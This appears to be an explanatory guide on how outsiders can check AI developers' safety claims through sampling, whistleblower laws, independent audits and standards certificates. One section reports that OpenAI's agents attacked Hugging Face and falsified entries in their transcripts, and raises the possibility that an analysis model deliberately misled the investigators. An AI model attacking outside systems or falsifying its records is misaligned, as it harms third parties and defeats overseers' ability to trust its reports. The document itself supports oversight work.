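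Part of the gap may reflect real disagreement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so reasonable reviewers could differ about whether an audit was good enough. But the Comptroller also found that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which makes careless checking the more likely explanation for much of the difference.

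The 17 problems don't give a breach rate, because they were potential violations, one company could account for several, and the 32 companies weren't a random sample. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. Outsiders' work can thus give a regulator a starting point. But the department checked only companies that had posted something, so an employer could stay out of the review by posting nothing.

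The department relied mainly on complaints to find other breaches, but people had trouble complaining. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case, the caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a system that misroutes complaints and can't distinguish compliance from unreported breaches would produce little evidence even if non-compliance were common. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about.

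### How many checks are enough

If outsiders can tell a breach from compliance, they don't need to check every deployer to find a breach. Suppose a share p of employers that deploy AI break a rule, and a checker picks n of them at random from a large population. The chance that all n comply is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one employer in ten breaks the rule, 22 checks give about a 90% chance of catching a breach. If only one in a hundred does, the same chance requires about 230 checks.

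When n random checks find no breach, the same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the breach rate. The bound is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding no breach, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For a reasonably large n, p is about 3/n. A journalist who checks 100 random employers and finds no breach can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3% break the rule. With 300 checks, the figure is about 1%. These figures are nearly the same whether the city has 10,000 employers or 100,000.

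But the sample has to be random, and the Comptroller's 32 companies were not chosen at random. A sample of employers that hire Cornell graduates may also poorly represent restaurants and warehouses. Each check also has to give a clear answer, but most of the students' searches ended in "unknown".

The checker must also be able to recognise a breach. If every potential violation the Comptroller identified was real, the city's reviewers may have spotted only about one in 17. When one employer in ten breaks the rule, a checker with that record would need about 390 checks for a 90% chance of catching a breach, compared with 22 for a checker who spots every breach. More careful checks could therefore save a lot of work.

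Sampling works for checking thousands of employers in a city, but not for checking frontier developers, because the public needs a finding about each one. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only two companies publicly known to meet California's definition of a frontier developer, OpenAI and xAI. Even if there are ten, finding no breach at nine doesn't show whether the tenth complied.

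Sampling can still help test a single product. If a tester makes 300 images from randomly chosen prompts and finds the required mark on all of them, she can be fairly confident that the system leaves no more than about 1% of such images unmarked. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safeguards against deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

### Evidence from employees

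Employees may be the only people who can describe a developer's internal models and unpublished tests without speaking for the company, but doing so can cost them money. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal the agreement.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, a developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to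 anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter. If a covered employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Critics say this covers too few people. One critic quoted in OnLabor lists contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees in other roles among those left out. An expert panel the governor convened recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Early drafts of the bill were also broad, but the San Francisco Public Press found that amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that protecting too many people would invite unfair use of the law, and that companies had a legitimate concern about trade secrets.

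The newspaper overstates its criticism when it says that the law protects only employees in safety roles, and generally only after harm has occurred. A covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, as long as the danger meets the high threshold for a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, so any employee who reasonably believes that the developer has broken the law can report it to the authorities, as the Institute for Law & AI explains.

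If the developer that said it had tested its model ran no tests, its statement probably violates SB 53, and a salesperson who knew this would be protected for reporting it. Suppose instead that the developer ran the tests and described them honestly, but an engineer outside the safety team believes the model could still help someone kill hundreds of people. The engineer may have no protection for reporting this, because nobody has broken a rule. In either case, these laws generally don't protect a contractor hired to run the tests. This is a serious gap, because developers often use contractors and outside evaluators for this work.

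The penalty for retaliation is also weak. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The prospect of a lawsuit may deter a large developer more, but according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, litigation is likely to be slow and expensive, partly because the statute is unclear about remedies.

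Illinois's protections take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also focuses on covered employees, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the authorities they can report to. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, other employees keep their rights under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law amends to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. New York relies on its existing law, which protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and doesn't require a risk of more than 50 deaths.

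These laws mostly help information reach officials. SB 53 bans only agreements that block protected disclosures, and it doesn't list journalists among the protected recipients, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the law bans confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send legislators and the governor a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the reports the office has reviewed.

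## Judging an independent audit

An audit sends an outsider into the company to look for problems, whether or not a whistleblower has come forward. Because auditors can read internal records and question staff, a good audit could answer all six questions about the example claim. But the company itself often decides what the auditor will examine and what the public will read.

### How an audit works and how it can fail

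An auditor starts with *criteria*, the requirements the company will be compared against. Financial auditors use accounting rules that apply to every company. Brundage and colleagues found no criteria for frontier AI that were both detailed enough and widely accepted, so an auditor may have to use the developer's own framework, even if it is weak.

An audit's *scope* is the models, dates and parts of the company it covers. For OpenAI, METR (2025) reviewed the company's experiments testing whether a malicious person could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to exceed OpenAI's danger thresholds. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines determined which kinds were in scope, and METR called the scope "intentionally narrow".

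A narrow review can be well done and still mislead people who take it as a verdict on the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the company's safest model and miss a riskier one that only staff use. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. And strong protection on a public product is little evidence that the model's weights are safe from theft.

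In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo expected to have six evaluators there for four months. Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Publishing the agreed scope before the work starts would make disputes about scope much easier to judge.

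*Access* limits what an auditor can discover. Most evaluators of frontier models have only the access an ordinary customer has, so they can't see how the company tested its models. If a company refuses an auditor's request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company. If the auditor doesn't mention the refusal, readers get the impression that the auditor looked and found nothing.

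The auditor then has to decide what evidence to accept. A written statement from the company is the easiest to get, but an auditor who relies on such statements is only repeating a self-report. The auditor can get much better evidence by choosing a sample of the company's tests and rerunning them. The auditor's own tests can lose their value if the company sees the questions and trains its next model on them. Auditors can plant distinctive text among the questions so that they can later tell whether this has happened.

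The auditor should also state in the *opinion* how thoroughly they tested the model and which later changes to the model would make the opinion out of date. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the auditor wrote "We found no evidence that the model can help with cyberattacks" after a month of hard testing or after one afternoon.

Finally, *publication* can fail even when the rest of an audit goes well. Some clients of New York City's bias auditors, for example, kept their results private. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarises a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what independent auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information. Protecting legitimate secrets justifies removing particular details, but not a veto over the whole report.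 Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors, put its objections on record and send disputes about redactions to an arbitrator.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The law's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the auditor to answer three main questions.

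1. Has the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and related duties?
2. Where did it materially deviate from those duties, why, and how could it improve?
3. How good are its internal controls, and has it given senior staff the responsibility and power to make them work?

To answer the first question, an auditor has to look at what staff did, because the Act requires a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it. But the audit doesn't cover the whole Act, as the summaries by Skadden and another law firm, Cooley, suggest. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so a developer could fail to report a serious incident to the state and still pass, unless its framework promised such reports or the developer made false statements about the risk.

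The Act doesn't define "substantially complied". Suppose a framework requires 40 tests before a release and the developer runs 39. One auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might disagree if the missing test was the one for biological weapons. Even if the auditor finds substantial compliance, the report must describe any deviations the auditor considers material, so readers may still learn about the missing test.

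The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Requiring that signature has improved results in financial auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act sets no explicit limit on auditors selling consulting services to the developer, on staff moving between the two firms or on how long a developer can keep the same auditor. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which might fill some of these gaps, but it doesn't specify those standards or create a body to inspect auditors' work.

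Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can make them read it on site and restrict their notes and copies, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a critical finding months later.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Cooley's summary says only that these officials get "the audit report", which could suggest that they see more than the public does. They can ask for access to the report under the Act, but the developer may still redact it, so the state will read much the same document as the public. The developer must keep an unredacted copy, however, which the Attorney General might be able to obtain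 in a lawsuit.

The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could hire its first auditor in 2028 and have nothing to publish until 2029.

Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the process. That is sound advice for a company, but the same legal risk may lead developers to press auditors for mild wording.

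### What Europe's platform audits have shown

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires annual audits of very large platforms and search engines, the same ones that must give researchers access to data. They pay an independent auditor to examine how well they have met their duties under the Act, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to set out how it will respond.

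These rules are stricter than those in Illinois in two ways. First, the auditor can't have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous year, must promise not to sell any in the following year, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Second, a company that removes confidential material from the public report must send regulators the complete version.

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. The auditors reached a separate conclusion on each duty, which is much more useful than one verdict on the whole company. Several large platforms received negative conclusions on some duties, so auditors were at least willing to criticise the companies that paid them.

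The overall verdicts were less informative. Under the EU's auditing rules, one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a minor lapse and a serious failure can lead to the same overall opinion. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones readers had most reason to care about. Because the Act requires "reasonable" measures against systemic risks, auditors had to decide for themselves what was reasonable. An auditor in Illinois will face the same difficulty with any framework that promises "appropriate safeguards".

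### Other proposals for American auditors

California's legislature passed SB 813 in August 2026. The Next Web reports that the bill requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Certification would give the public some reason to trust these organisations, but using them would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could choose not to hire one. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns outside verification of AI.

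Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A registry would help readers identify an auditor and find out whether others have complained, but being listed wouldn't show that an auditor is any good.

PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that in December 2026, California lawmakers proposed stationing independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. A resident auditor could watch decisions as staff made them instead of reading documents prepared for a visit. But auditors who work beside the same people for years may come to share their views. Whether they stay independent would depend largely on who employs them and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

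### How much assurance an audit gives

None of these American proposals specifies how sure an auditor has to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to make this clearer. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
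|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
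| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

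For the example claim, the difference between the first two levels matters most. An AAL-1 auditor could test the model and read the developer's account of its own tests, but would largely have to trust that account. An AAL-2 auditor could rerun some of the developer's tests, check that staff had followed the release procedure and confirm that the model on sale is the one the auditor examined.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing assessments, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, reached AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, but that the top two levels were not yet feasible. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic now goes beyond AAL-1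 in one respect, but to reach AAL-2 the auditor must also use that access to check the company's tests and practices.

Brundage and colleagues also found that public reporting on outside assessments was sparse and inconsistent. System cards sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and often left out the evaluators' methods. The contracts were usually confidential. Most assessments covered a model only once, and few covered how the company made decisions. A reader who sees "external experts tested this model" therefore can't tell whether the work reached even AAL-1.

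The levels are a useful vocabulary, but they remain a proposal. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain and acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call AAL-1 work an audit. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain if governments required more assessments. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence that more expensive audits find more problems.

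### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders examine what had happened. Their investigation shows how these choices work in practice. Two of them worked for METR and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the investigation's terms and limitations. The investigators weren't comparing OpenAI's conduct with a rule, as they would in a compliance audit, but an auditor would have faced most of the same problems.

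OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A regulator would probably have started with the excluded questions. The public can't learn from the report, however accurate it is, whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments.

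The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' messages and roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators checked whether it had left out anything important. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check was clever because it tested one set of records against another, but it wasn't fully independent of OpenAI, which had supplied both sets. Many transcripts also had small gaps or entries that agents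 had falsified.

The original plan gave Wijk and colleagues only two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, and they then substantially expanded and revised their report. If they had stopped after the first visit, the public would have received a less reliable report that could still be called an "independent investigation".

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators used AI agents to analyse it. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They checked what they could but had to rely heavily on its work, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Future investigators could use another developer's model to analyse a sample of the same records.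 The company would have to allow this, perhaps by running a downloadable model on its own premises.

METR took no payment for the investigation, only free credits for using OpenAI's model, worth about $400,000 (METR, 2026). That sum could pay for an entire AAL-1 audit, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Free credits are less worrying than a fee because they don't pay anyone's salary. But the credits let OpenAI control how much analysis the investigators could do and which model they could easily use.

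OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the high-level scope and terms of the work. It also gave feedback that led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but that is better than having to trust OpenAI. The report seems to be good evidence of how the agents behaved but very limited evidence of how the company behaved.

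### What financial auditing can teach

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can study a company's secrets and publish a conclusion that other people rely on. It also shows what can go wrong when the company pays the auditor. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services.

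Enron provided less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen, but it was far more important to Andersen's Houston office and to the partners who managed the account. Brundage and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to cite it as an example of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Some other fields treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but applying a limit like that to the whole firm wouldn't have caught the problem at Andersen. Judging an auditor's independence also requires asking what the individual auditors would lose by upsetting the client, and what else their firm sells to it.

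In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work and punish bad auditing. Public companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors and think AI auditing should move away from having the audited company pay.

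Frontier AI auditors may be under even more pressure than Andersen was, because they have so few possible clients. An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on a company for access, since a company that dislikes its findings can refuse to let it back in. Paying auditors from a common fund would solve only part of the problem. Auditors would also need a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

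AI auditors also have fewer ways to check a company's claims with a third party. A financial auditor can ask a bank how much money a client has. The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in 2020 showed why this matters. Its auditor had relied on other documents for years without getting proper confirmation from the bank, and €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in its accounts turned out not to exist. When a developer says it ran a safety test, the auditor may have no equivalent of the bank to ask. A cloud provider could perhaps confirm that the developer used its computers that day, but not what the test found.

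### Questions to ask about a published audit

Suppose the developer releases a new model in March 2028 and again says that it tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release, as its framework requires. It later publishes an Illinois audit, in which the auditor concludes that the developer substantially complied. A reader could ask the following questions.

- **What did the framework require?** If it called for one weak test, the audit may confirm the claim without showing that the model is safe.
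- **Did the auditor examine this release?** An auditor who sampled two of the year's five releases may not have looked at this one.
- **What did the auditor see?** Dated test logs are good evidence that testing came before release. A manager's statement is not.
- **Did the auditor rerun any tests, and on which version?** Without this, the developer may have tested a different model from the one on sale or left out bad results.
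- **What deviations did the auditor find?** "Substantially complied" could still be the conclusion if the developer had skipped a test or finished it a week after the launch.
- **Who chose and paid the auditor, and what else does the auditor sell to the developer?** The Act requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest, so a report with nothing on the subject is incomplete.
- **What did the developer redact?** If the test results are missing, the reader should look for a statement from the auditor that the published version still gives a fair account of them.

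## Reading standards and certificates

Laws often require a company to "manage risk" without specifying what that involves. A technical standard can supply the detail. A certificate can show that an outside body checked a company against that standard, but certificates are easy to misread.

### From "manage risk" to a testable requirement

EU tobacco law is a simple example. It limits a cigarette's tar emissions to 10 milligrams, and ISO standards specify how a laboratory must measure them. Any competent laboratory can follow the method and compare its result with the limit.

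A duty to "manage risk" has no number to check against, so standards for AI usually break it into steps. A standard might require a developer to list the foreseeable harms, set a limit for acceptable test results before testing, keep the test records and have a named manager approve the remaining risk. An auditor can check each step, for example by checking whether the developer set the limit before it ran the tests. But if the developer chooses the limit, it can choose a lax one and still meet the standard.

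A *product standard* sets requirements for what a company sells, such as a toy. A *management system standard* covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, checks its own work and corrects mistakes. A company can meet a management system standard without any outsider testing its products. Other standards apply to certifiers.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. ISO wrote it with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An organisation must decide which of its activities the system covers, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for any model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for certifiers and covers what their auditors must know about AI and how much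 time an audit should take.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is free and voluntary. It groups an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, these mean assigning responsibility, identifying possible harms, testing for them and deciding what to do about them. One outcome under "manage" is a decision on whether to go ahead with development or deployment, but NIST doesn't specify which test results should stop a release.

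California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so some will probably cite NIST's framework. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so "We follow the NIST framework" is a self-report. A reader should look for the specific outcomes the company says it has achieved and its evidence for them.

### The European standards

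The EU gives some standards a legal effect. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then called a *harmonised standard*. A provider that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

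Providers may comply in another way, but then they have to show that their method is good enough. *Is it really all about the money*, a commentary on European standardisation, notes that the EU Court of Justice recognised in 2012 that the presumption can make a "voluntary" standard mandatory in practice.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and later.

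EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard for the AI Act so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it harmonised in July, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its legal effect from 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The table shows the status of this standard and the other main documents. National standards bodies and others can comment on a draft at the enquiry stage.

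| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Published 2023; certifiers issue certificates |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Published 2025 |
| NIST framework | Managing AI risk in any organisation | Published 2023; voluntary, no certificate |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers of high-risk systems | Harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
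| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; publication planned for May 2027 |

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* give the planned dates for the last two drafts. These dates leave little room for delay. EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and takes as long to reach the Journal, providers will have about three months to apply it before the first high-risk rules take effect.

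None of these European standards covers a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models. It refers developers to the Code of Practice instead, but the European Parliament points out that following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### When providers may assess themselves

Most providers of high-risk systems may carry out their own conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the AI Act. A company that sells software for sorting job applications checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on its product. No outside body has to examine the software first. The same is true of systems for education, credit scoring and border control, apart from some that use biometrics.

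Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, have stricter rules. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or *common specifications*, which the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the system. Finishing the European standards could reduce outside checking of these systems, because more providers could then assess themselves. For AI in products such as medical devices, providers follow the procedure in the law on that product, which often requires an outside examiner.

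An outsider can often tell which route a provider took by looking at the CE mark. If a notified body assessed the system, the body's four-digit identification number follows the mark. A CE mark without a number usually means the provider assessed the system itself. General-purpose models don't go through either procedure, so the developer in the example can release its model in the EU without a conformity assessment.

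### Checking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose the developer that says it tested its model for dangerous capabilities before release also displays an ISO/IEC 42001 badge on its website. A reader can check the badge as follows.

1. Find the certificate itself, often on the company's security or "trust" page, and see who issued it. ISO itself certifies nobody, so "ISO certified" means little without the name of a certifier.
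2. Read the scope, which states which legal entity, sites and activities the certificate covers. A certificate for "customer support services using AI" wouldn't cover the training and testing of models.
3. Check the certifier's accreditation. The certificate should carry the mark of an accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, whose online directory shows what the certifier may certify. A certifier with accreditation for information security may have none for AI management systems.
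4. Check the dates and the current status. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year, but a certifier can suspend or withdraw one early. Certifiers should normally tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is still valid.

Suppose the certificate is genuine, covers "the development and provision of AI models" and dates from May 2026. It shows that an outside body examined the developer's management system and found a process for assessing risks, people responsible for it and a way to correct mistakes. This is some reason to believe the developer tests its models, since a company that ignores its own procedures could lose its certificate.

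But the certificate doesn't show that this model passed its tests, or even that anyone ran them. The certifier finished its work seven months before the model's release in December. The next yearly audit may not cover the model either, because auditors look at a sample of records and might choose a different model. A certifier can also issue a certificate while minor problems remain, if the company plans to fix them, and the audit report describing those problems usually stays private.

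The public therefore cannot use the certificate to answer any of the six questions about the claim, including which version the developer tested and whether it is the one on sale. People should learn more from the Illinois audit. They could learn still more from a product certificate, but certifiers would first need an agreed test and pass mark for dangerous capabilities.

### Paying to read the rules

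People need to read the standard to know what a certificate or a presumption of conformity means. ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, and copyright prevents buyers from posting it online. That price is trivial for a large company, but probably not for a job applicant who wants to know what a hiring tool had to comply with. Charging people to read standards that have legal effects is hard to reconcile with Rawls's doctrine that rules should be public.

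The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a case that began in 2018. Right to Know, an Irish group, and Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit run by the American activist Carl Malamud, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

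In March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal (case C-588/21 P). It had held in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and it now found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, based on the rule of law and openness. The court reasoned that people need to know their rights and obligations, and that those whom a law protects should be able to check whether companies follow it. The court relied on EU law, but its reasoning is very close to Rawls's.

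Verfassungsblog (2024) noted that the ruling left open whether the EU now had to publish harmonised standards in full or only release them on request, and whether they were still under copyright. According to Euronews (2024), CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment did not call their copyright into question, while the applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset" of the European system.

The changes that followed were limited. National standards bodies set up online reading platforms, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, by the German workplace safety organisation KAN, reports that 3,614 of CEN and CENELEC's 24,982 standards were harmonised in early 2026. Germany's standards body, DIN, offered 446 free of charge. Visitors to its platform can read them on screen but have to pay to download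 or print them.

The international bodies ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024, arguing among other things that it should have consulted them before releasing standards based on their texts, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025). While the dispute continues, no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts have reached the Commission for citation since March 2024, according to *Common Specifications* by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). One result of free access, at least for now, is that companies can't get a presumption of conformity from new standards based on those texts.

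The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in an April 2026 judgment on the tobacco rules, summarised in its *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted to check whether cigarettes met the legal limits. The court held that people in the foundation's position must have free access to the ISO standards the law prescribes for measuring emissions, and that the EU should bear the cost. Again, it did not abolish copyright in standards.

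EN 18286 should now be free to read, since the Official Journal cites it. These rulings don't clearly help people who want to read ISO/IEC 42001, because the AI Act doesn't require anyone to use it. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a law that would create free online repositories for standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it, and it might not make purely international standards free to read.

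### Who should write the standards

There are good reasons to leave much of this work to standards bodies. Engineers who build AI systems know more than most legislators about what a test can measure and what it would cost. An international standard also lets a developer use one set of procedures in many countries, though some countries may not accept the resulting certificate.

Public authorities also keep some control. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the AI standards committee. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to one it has cited.

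The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, that a few large companies dominated the committee. The group had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. Outsiders therefore can't easily test the accusation, though the lack of documents doesn't prove it. The reply also suggests that the Commission wasn't well placed to judge how balanced the committee was.

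Standards also take a long time to develop. The Commission puts the average at six years and hopes its proposed law will cut this to four. But working faster can make it harder for outsiders to influence the result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if a delayed AI standard does well enough at the enquiry stage, the bodies can publish it without a final vote and leave any comments for the next version. A civil-society group could then find a serious flaw in a draft, and the standard could still take effect without a fix. EN 18286 seems to have had a final vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records one closing in June 2026.

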